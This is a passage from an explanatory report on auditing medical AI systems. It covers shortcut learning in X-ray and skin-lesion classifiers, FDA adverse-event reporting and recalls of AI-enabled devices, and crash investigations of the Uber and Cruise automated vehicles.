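When the network was trained on the balanced set, in which the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis, it did about equally well in both tests. When it was trained on the unbalanced sets, in which the hospital did help, the AUC was higher than for the balanced set at the hospitals that had supplied the training data and lower in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the difference between the two tests was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets.

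Researchers found this shortcut, like the underdiagnosis, by comparing outcomes. Heatmaps helped only afterwards, and they explained the network that identified the hospital, not the one that detected pneumonia. They highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have been enough, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 regions on average.

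Models trained and tested at a single hospital can also learn shortcuts. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. Zech and colleagues learned only later that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

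### Finding the cause of a performance drop

Testing a network at a new hospital can reveal that it does worse there without revealing why. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used explanation methods to look for the cause. Several teams had reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negatives from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

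DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 112,120 NIH images without COVID-19 and 408 images with it that other researchers had collected from publications and websites. They made a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, where they expected fewer differences between the positive and negative images. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.99 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. For networks trained on the Spanish dataset, the AUC fell from 0.995 on new Spanish images to 0.70 on images from the first dataset.

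Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders.

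They confirmed the role of the letters by editing the images. When they put the marker from a positive image onto a negative one, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly even. They also made 1,000 swaps using random patches of the same size, and few had as large an effect (p = 0.005).

In this study, comparing outcomes revealed a problem, explanations suggested what it was, and edited images confirmed it. The number of explanations also mattered. Several teams that developed COVID-19 networks had published saliency maps for only one to three X-rays and reported no shortcuts.

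DeGrave and colleagues cropped the images to the central 75% to remove the letters and retrained the networks, but performance on outside data did not improve. They suspect that the networks switched to other shortcuts. When they instead used positive and negative images from the same hospitals and the same period, the AUC on outside data rose from 0.70 to 0.80, even though the new training set was about a twentieth of the size.

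Auditors can also check the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one type of shortcut, such as differences in sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues took their better data from one of those three, BIMCV. The method can detect only shortcuts that someone has built a detector for.

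Some shortcuts also work on data from a new hospital, so an outside test will not reveal them. In both the COVID-19 datasets, men made up a higher proportion of the positive cases than of the negative ones, and networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. A network could therefore use sex to improve its accuracy on both datasets. That improvement would disappear wherever the disease affected men and women equally.

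### Counterfactual images of skin lesions

In the COVID-19 study, the researchers knew to look for a problem because performance had dropped. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) did not decide in advance which faults to test for when they examined five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in December 2023.

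The researchers extracted two of the classifiers from the Android installation files of the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. Two others, DeepDerm and ModelDerm 2018, came from academic research, and the fifth was a smaller version of a competition winner. A later version of ModelDerm had a CE mark, but its developers declined to share the weights because they planned to commercialise it, so the audit covers the older version.

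For each classifier, the researchers trained one generative network on ordinary photographs and another on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Each network used a single image to make two counterfactual images, one that was classified as benign and one that was classified as malignant. The researchers modified an existing technique so that it changed only features that affected the classifier's output.

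Two dermatologists independently compared the images in each pair and described the differences in their own words. They did not know which classifier the pair came from or which image that classifier had called malignant. After each had judged 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a list of features. The dermatologists could then choose from the list or add new features. The final analysis used 192 photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. At the reported pace of 20 pairs in half an hour, that is about 24 hours of work for each dermatologist.

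Many of the features that influenced the classifiers were medically sensible. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference between the images for every classifier, and it nearly always made a melanoma result more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its texture, hair and pinkness. Pinker images made DeepDerm more likely to classify a lesion as benign and Scanoma more likely to classify it as malignant.

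The researchers tested the effect of colour by shifting the tint of 20,260 dermatoscope images and rerunning the classifiers. The classifiers' outputs changed in the directions expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. A change of lighting or camera settings could therefore affect a diagnosis. Colour was the only feature they tested this way, because no available tool could reliably change most of the others one at a time.

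This is the clearest case of an explanation method revealing a problem that nobody was looking for. A saliency map would probably have missed the tint because the tint covers the whole image. A subgroup audit could have found it only if someone had recorded the lighting. All five classifiers did poorly on 282 Stanford photographs that were not in their training data, but that result alone would not have pointed to skin texture or colour.

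In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin pushed all the classifiers towards "malignant". The effect appeared most often in the competition classifier, which had been trained only on light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not determine whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to shadows and camera exposure, because the generated images can mix these. The method also depends on people seeing and naming the differences, so it could miss patterns that only a network detects. How often the dermatologists noticed a feature does not show how strongly it affected the classifier.

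A much simpler test found a shortcut in an authorised product. As DeGrave recounts in the thesis, researchers compared the outputs of a CE-approved skin-cancer system before and after someone marked the patient's skin with violet surgical ink, and found that the system relied partly on the ink. Because they already suspected the ink, they did not need an explanation method.

### Race in medical images

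Radiologists generally assume they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. The chest X-ray networks remained accurate on images from other hospitals.

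The researchers tested possible clues separately to find out how the networks recognised race. Predicting race from body-mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, from diagnoses at most 0.61, and from breast density and age together 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave only 0.65. The networks could still recognise race after the researchers removed the brightness information that distinguishes bone.

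Damaging the images did not isolate the cause either. After one filter removed everything but fine texture, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays, yet the networks still performed well. One-ninth of an image was usually almost as informative as the whole. Saliency maps did not consistently highlight any region, and when the researchers covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but remained at 0.67 or higher. The researchers had discovered the ability by measuring prediction accuracy, and the explanation methods failed to account for it.

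Other researchers have had different results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart but were much less successful with race, especially at other institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks relied on known differences between the patient groups. Jabbour, who later led the experiment with biased pneumonia models, obtained an AUC of only 0.66 for such attributes on chest X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the way Jabbour's team trained its network may have reduced performance. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

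If networks can recognise race in an X-ray, deleting race from the patient's record does not stop them from using it. But a network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it for a diagnosis, and Gichoya and colleagues did not measure whether their networks' diagnoses were worse for any group.

### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for a connection between the two. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnosis, the training method, the settings and the protected characteristic (age, sex, race, or sex and race together). They then kept each network's internal layers fixed and trained a new final layer to predict that characteristic instead of the disease, to measure how much information about it the network contained.

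Networks whose internal activity contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The gaps reached 30 percentage points between age groups. The correlation between demographic information and gap size was 0.82 for age in identifying X-rays with no finding, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. This is consistent with the networks using demographics as shortcuts, but does not prove that they did.

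The researchers tried several corrections, including training more often on groups with few examples, giving more weight to the group with the worst results, and penalising the network when someone could predict a patient's group from its internal activity. These worked well on new images from the hospital that supplied the training data. When ordinary networks looked for enlarged hearts, their rates of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the corrected networks closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

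However, when the task was to identify X-rays with no finding, networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration, meaning how well a predicted probability matches the actual frequency. A score of 20% could then mean a different level of risk in younger patients than in older ones.

Yang and colleagues next tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a high AUC at the original hospital generally had a high AUC elsewhere too, but fairness was less predictable. For fluid around the lungs and age, the networks that were fairest at the original hospital were also the fairest elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere (−0.50). Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and characteristic, five had a negative correlation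 and three a weak positive one. In those eight cases, a manufacturer that chose the fairest network at the original hospital would have had little reason to expect it to be the fairest elsewhere. Networks that contained less demographic information were often fairer at the other hospitals.

A hospital that buys a corrected product therefore has reason to audit it on its own patients, but it may not have enough of them. A margin of five points requires about 290 diseased patients per group. A small hospital could need years to collect that many cases, and the manufacturer may have updated the network by then.

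### What audits miss

Auditors can compare only groups that someone has recorded. In the study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, only one of the three collections included data on race and insurance, and insurance was a rough substitute for income. Gichoya and colleagues left out Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them differently. Technical details can also be missing. Nobody would have thought to compare error rates by manufacturer until the researchers at Mount Sinai discovered the difference between the departments' machines.

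Even when the information exists, researchers may not use it. According to *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review of models that combine several kinds of data, most studies report only overall performance. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, marks down several studies for lacking a subgroup analysis or a test at an outside hospital.

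Small samples become a bigger problem as the groups become more specific. Dividing a test set of 1,000 diseased patients by sex, five age bands and five racial categories produces 50 groups with an average of 20 patients each. At a sensitivity of 75%, the margin of error for a group of 20 would be about 19 percentage points. With 50 comparisons, two or three groups would also be likely to look significantly different by chance. Even if all eight of JLK's scans from Asian and Pacific Islander patients had shown bleeds and the network had found every one, its true sensitivity in this group could have been as low as 63%.

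An audit may also find a gap without identifying its cause. The underdiagnosis of Black patients in MIMIC-CXR could come from errors in the original reports, differences in the illnesses these patients had, a shortage of training examples or the use of race as a shortcut. Adding more X-rays from Black patients would not help much if the reports were wrong. Gichoya and colleagues also cite earlier work that found no significant correlation between a group's share of the data and the disparities.

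Radiologists could check the reports by rereading a sample of the X-rays without knowing the patients' race. Testing the race shortcut directly is harder because nobody has yet located the information about race in an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues could swap the letters on their COVID-19 images because they knew where the letters were.

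## Adverse-event reports and recalls of medical devices

Once a medical device is on sale, the regulator learns of its failures mainly through written reports of individual events in hospitals and homes, rather than from test cases chosen by an auditor. In the United States, these reports go into a public FDA database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

### How a malfunction reaches the regulator

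Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient surgery centres must report adverse events. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a manufacturer must report when it learns of information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) that manufacturers file most reports under a 30-day rule, but that a five-day rule applies when they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

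Hospitals have a narrower reporting duty than manufacturers. They must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Doctors and patients may report anything voluntarily.

Suppose bleed-detection software misses a bleed and a radiologist finds it an hour later in the ordinary queue. If the patient recovers, the hospital has no duty to tell anyone. If it tells the manufacturer anyway, the manufacturer has to decide whether the miss was a malfunction, since nobody expected the software to catch every bleed.

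FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields of a MAUDE record, including the brand name, model number, date, type of event (death, serious injury or malfunction), a description of what happened, the manufacturer's comments and whether the manufacturer examined the device. There is no separate field for the software version, the image or measurements the AI model received, or the score it gave. A reporter who knows the version can type it into the description.

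Reporters also choose codes for what went wrong. In reports received between 29 April and 27 August 2026, the FDA counted 156,996 uses of "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" and 11,850 of "Computer Software Problem". A neural network's missed diagnosis could go under either code, grouped with faulty test strips under the first or crashed programs under the second. The FDA also counted 72,988 uses of "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" and 15,295 of a code meaning that no suitable code existed.

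Some records cover many events. In 2019, FDA said it had ended a programme that let companies file quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, but it continued to allow summary reports through exemptions. A study in *The BMJ*, described by Kenner (2026) in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, found that 38% of summary reports listed the device problem as "insufficient information". Another 11% were wrongly marked as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

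FDA is also replacing MAUDE. In March 2026 it announced that AEMS, a single system for all its products, would take over by the end of May and publish reports in real time. In mid-July, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as updated monthly. Faster publication will not add details missing from the reports, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) warns that the new system will drop some adverse-event codes, which could make older and newer reports harder to compare.

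An adverse-event report does not establish what caused the event. The person filing it may know only that the device was in use when something went wrong, and the manufacturer may never have examined the device. Under the reporting rules, filing is not an admission that the device was at fault. FDA warns against using the reports to calculate how often events happen, compare devices or measure changes over time, because many events go unreported and the database does not record how often people use each device.

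### The TruDi navigation system

Reuters encountered these limits in a February 2026 investigation of the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. Tuoi Tre News carried the investigation under the title *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device. By then, FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

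The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. In one case, fluid from around the brain leaked out of the patient's nose. In another, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on them in June 2022 and May 2023. One patient argues that the product was "arguably safer" before the change. The other alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something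 went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

The role of machine learning in TruDi matters to the dispute. A clearance summary from July 2023, reproduced online by Innolitics, describes how TruDi locates an instrument. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the software uses that current to calculate the tip's position. The surgical team aligns an earlier CT or MR scan with the patient's head, a step called registration, and a tracker fixed to the forehead compensates for movement. The screen then shows the tip as an icon on the scan.

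According to an Acclarent post that Reuters quotes, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the doctor selects. If that is all it does, it could mislabel a structure or suggest a bad route, but it would not put the instrument's icon in the wrong place, which is the complaint in most of the reports.

Ordinary software can put the icon in the wrong place, as happened in one version of TruDi. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units running version 2.3.1, which showed the tip of a particular curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The listed risks include leaking brain fluid and damage to the base of the skull, which resemble some of the injuries in the reports. FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change", and the remedy was version 2.3.2. The recall record does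 not mention machine learning. The curette fault is also unlikely to explain the strokes, because both patients were having their sinuses widened with a balloon.

### What would tie the rise to the model

Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to about 25 a year (a hundred in about four years), roughly a ninefold increase. To find out whether the machine learning caused any of that increase, an investigator would first need the number of operations in each period, which Reuters did not report. For example, if surgeons had used TruDi 4,000 times before the change and 50,000 times after it, both periods would have two reports per thousand operations.

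Even a real rise in the rate could come from changes in reporting. News of a lawsuit may prompt hospitals to report problems they would have ignored before, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

Knowing which software version each hospital was using would help to show whether publicity or the update caused the rise in reports. Hospitals rarely all update on the same day, so an investigator could compare those using the new version with those still using the old one over the same months. Reports should rise in both groups if publicity is the cause, but at each hospital only after it updates if the new software is. The investigator would also need to know whether surgeons had the machine-learning features switched on.

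To explain an individual injury, the investigator needs the inputs from that operation: the scan, the registration points, the magnetic readings, the tool in use and the settings. TruDi could not archive patient data until version 3, which was cleared in July 2023, after both stroke operations. The hospital probably still has the scan, but the magnetic readings may be gone.

With the inputs, the investigator could replay the operation on the old and new software and compare each result with the instrument's true position, which they might be able to infer from a later scan of the injury.

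| Replay result | What to examine next |
|---|---|
| Both versions show the same wrong position | The sensor, the registration and code that the versions share |
| Only the new version is wrong | The parts of the software that changed |
| Both versions show the correct position | The live display, the surgeon's actions and the completeness of the recording |

A result in the second row would not yet show that the model caused the problem, because an update usually changes other code too. The investigator would have to replay the case again with only the model swapped or switched off. The same procedure would apply to a complaint about a mislabelled artery or a bad route.

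An investigator can use replay to find which component produced the wrong information without understanding the network's weights. Replay cannot show whether the surgeon would have avoided the artery with better information.

### What MAUDE records about AI-enabled devices

Babic and colleagues studied AI-enabled devices as a whole, linking 823 devices cleared through the 510(k) route to 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a bioMérieux instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth. They reported that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own table suggests less concentration, with 82% of the reports under the four most common product codes.

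A product may have many reports because it has more users or a more conscientious manufacturer, rather than because it is more dangerous. Conversely, a platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Basic facts were missing more often than in reports about medical devices generally:

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Medical devices generally |
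|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts given with it (610 of 943) come to 65%. A few products dominate the sample, so the gaps may also reflect who uses those products more than the AI itself. People use the glucose monitor at home, for example, and DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

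The event categories were unreliable as well. Manufacturers classed 91% of the reports as malfunctions and two reports as deaths. In both death reports, the family member who called DarioHealth did not blame the monitor. Some reports classed as malfunctions described user errors, such as taking a reading with an expired cartridge of test strips.

One of the injury reports concerned HeartFlow, whose software analyses blood flow to the heart. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result, later developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent heart procedure. The company investigated and found that a human analyst had made a mistake and the software had worked properly. Someone who looked only at the report's category would have counted this as an injury caused by an AI-enabled device.

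Reuters found a similar problem in more recent data. At least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 concerned products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest could involve broken hardware, user mistakes or unrecognised model errors.

At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use a neural network, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 episodes and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, but declined to explain each one fully. The company could evidently tell a model's error from a display fault, but outsiders have its conclusion without the full analysis behind it.

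### Failures that no single report can show

Many faults in a model are visible only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient is healthy, the prediction may still be sound, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are clearly wrong, even though no one could tell this from any one healthy patient's record.

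Drift is a change after a device goes on sale that makes its model less suitable for its current patients. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as may happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat older patients. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. This would have happened with the pneumonia models that treated asthma as protective if hospitals had stopped sending asthma patients straight to intensive care. More of those patients would have died, even though their records would have looked the same.

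Suppose a hospital sees 200 brain bleeds a year and its detection software finds 97% of them, missing six. After a change of scanner, the software finds only 90% and misses 20. Each of the 14 extra misses looks like the six the hospital would have had anyway. If radiologists find all 20 bleeds in time, the hospital has no injury to report, even though the software has become much worse.

MAUDE has no category for this, for a higher error rate in one group of patients, or for a model that gives very different answers to two nearly identical patients. Someone can discover that last problem only by comparing the two patients' results. Doctors who find a product useless may ignore it, and they have no reason to file a report. In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a review of American, British and Australian data, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024)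 also expected indirect harms to be particularly under-reported. One such harm would be a delay in treatment because software failed to move a scan up the queue.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on changes in training data and conditions of use. These reports would provide the group-level information that individual adverse-event reports lack, provided the manufacturer had noticed the changes.

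### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an adverse-event report, because a company has decided that it needs to correct or remove its product. A recall may involve only installing new software, as in the case of TruDi.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, with an interquartile range of 263 to 1,092 days. An earlier research letter that Reuters cites counted 182 recalls of 60 AI-enabled devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

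The models in the recalled products had not necessarily failed, since a scanner that contains a learned model can also have a loose part or an electrical fault. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices.

To see which problems were associated with recalls, Ren and colleagues combined MAUDE with safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They sorted the problems into the 27 broad categories of an international coding scheme, in which a single category covers all software, both hand-written code and trained models. The most common category among the 43 recalled devices was usage (12 devices), meaning that someone had not used the device as the manufacturer expected, followed by software (11) and incorrect output (10).

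Ren and colleagues then estimated hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 3 means that, among devices not yet recalled, those with the problem are three times as likely to be recalled in the next short period as otherwise similar devices without it. Each estimate has a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

| Problem reported | Devices with the problem | Recalled | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
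|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 31 | 12 | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Insufficient information | 18 | 9 | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |

These intervals are consistent with almost no association and with one more than tenfold. A higher risk of recall is more likely than a lower one, but the intervals are too wide to show whether usage problems or insufficient information matters more, or to predict what will happen to a particular product. For example, a typical radiology device with a usage problem in the European notices and no clinical study has an estimated 48.8% chance of recall within a year, with an interval from 9.8% to 98.3%.

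Ren and colleagues examined more than 30 variables and counted an association as an increased risk if there was at least an 80% probability that the ratio exceeded 1. Their method shrinks weak associations towards zero, which reduces false findings, but some may remain. By the same standard, temperature problems appeared to lower the risk of recall, but this result is based on a single recalled device.

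The analysis records whether anyone ever reported a given problem with a device, but does not show whether the report came before the recall or concerned the same fault. A European safety notice may even be the manufacturer's announcement of the recall. The data therefore do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that use-related problems "most often triggered recalls".

The link with "insufficient information" could reflect the opacity of black-box models, because a company that could not work out why its network had failed might choose that code. Ren and colleagues suggest that such reports may conceal serious malfunctions. But a company could also choose the code because a customer stopped answering its calls, as happened to DarioHealth, or because it had not investigated thoroughly. "Usage" is also ambiguous. If a hospital runs a model on patients unlike those in its training data,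 one person might call that misuse and another a defect in the model.

### Logs, replay and monitoring for drift

The basic records of a missed bleed are the software version, images, score and alert. A useful log would also contain the alert threshold and the times when the system sent the alert and someone opened it. Crash investigators rely on similar records from automated vehicles. The log should keep the scan as the network received it, which may differ from the original in the hospital's archive if part of the file was lost in transit.

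Replay then narrows down the fault, because a network with frozen weights gives the same score for the same input. If the replayed score is below the threshold, the network missed the bleed. If it is above the threshold and the log shows that no alert went out, the fault is in the code around the network. If the alert went out but nobody opened it, the hospital needs to review its own procedures. Running the original scan as well would show whether missing images changed the score.

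Monitoring for drift can detect failures that individual reports miss. The simplest kind tracks the inputs and scores, such as the average brightness of the scans or the share that trigger an alert. It does not require the correct diagnoses, so it can detect a change within days, but a rise in the alert rate may only mean that more patients have bleeds. It can also miss concept drift, where the relationship between the inputs and the correct diagnoses changes while the inputs and scores stay the same.

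To measure accuracy directly, the hospital has to compare the alerts with confirmed diagnoses, which takes longer. The hospital with 200 bleeds a year sees about 17 a month. If its detector still finds 97% of them, it will miss two or more in about one month out of eleven by chance. If sensitivity has fallen to 90%, it will miss two or more in about half of all months. One bad month is therefore weak evidence that sensitivity has fallen, and the hospital would have to watch for several months or pool its results with others. The manufacturer can do this more easily because it can combine data from all its customers.

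If replay shows that the network gave the wrong score, interpretability methods could help the investigator find out why. A counterfactual image might suggest that the network mistook blood beside the skull for bone, and the investigator could test that idea by editing the scan. Researchers did something similar with the COVID-19 networks and skin-lesion classifiers, but in those cases they were auditing the systems rather than investigating a reported injury.

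No published root-cause analysis of a malfunction in a marketed medical device appears to have used an interpretability method. Acclarent's recall identified a software version and a tool, HeartFlow identified an analyst's mistake, and Medtronic has not published its method. Companies may use interpretability methods internally, but they seldom publish their investigations. For most events in MAUDE, the public record does not establish that a model was at fault, so there is no confirmed model failure to explain.

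## Accident investigations of automated vehicles

Vehicle crash investigators usually have much better records than investigators of medical malfunctions. Automated vehicles store what their sensors detected and what each part of the software did with it. The United States also has an independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that reconstructs individual crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigates defects and oversees recalls.

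### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's driving software was in control, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The NTSB's final report describes software that worked in stages. Lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras detected objects. A classification stage labelled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". A prediction stage then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its label. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. If the predicted path crossed the SUV's, a planning stage changed the SUV's speed or direction.

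The prediction stage ignored all of an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
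| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. After most changes of label, it had only a single position for her, which does not show direction, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would follow its lane, but she was walking across that lane towards the SUV's path. Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, but the software could still have predicted her crossing from her speed and direction if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

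These errors used up the time the SUV needed to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. From 45 mph, the SUV would cover about 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped, or 42 metres in total, ignoring any delay in the brakes. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the label first changed to "bicycle". When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained.

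Uber's design treated any situation that needed harder braking than these limits as an emergency. The software then held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator. Uber added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because a false alarm might make the SUV brake violently. After that second, the software would brake up to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

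The one-second period ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. The operator took the wheel almost at the moment of impact, and the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator had spent about five of the last six seconds looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

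### Diagnosis from module logs

Investigators built this timeline by playing back the data that Uber's software had recorded. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The labels were wrong, but the later stages processed them as Uber had designed.

Because the logs recorded each label separately from the predicted path and the braking decision, the NTSB could identify the design choices that made changes of label dangerous, though it did not explain why the classification stage kept changing the label. Uber then revised those design choices so that the software kept an object's history after a change of label and braked hard even when this would only reduce the force of a collision. Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

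The investigators also considered whether Volvo's own collision-avoidance system would have prevented the crash. Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere. Volvo simulated the system with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The SUV avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

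An investigation like this depends on the company's cooperation. Uber had decided what to log, it supplied the data, and its chief of staff for the project sat on the NTSB's vehicle automation group. Investigators also cannot use module logs to explain a fault inside a single network. To find out why the network mistook Herzberg for a vehicle, Uber would have had to change the recorded inputs and run the network again, as auditors of medical models do.

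### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released a report of an investigation by a law firm it had hired. The report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which examined the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame.

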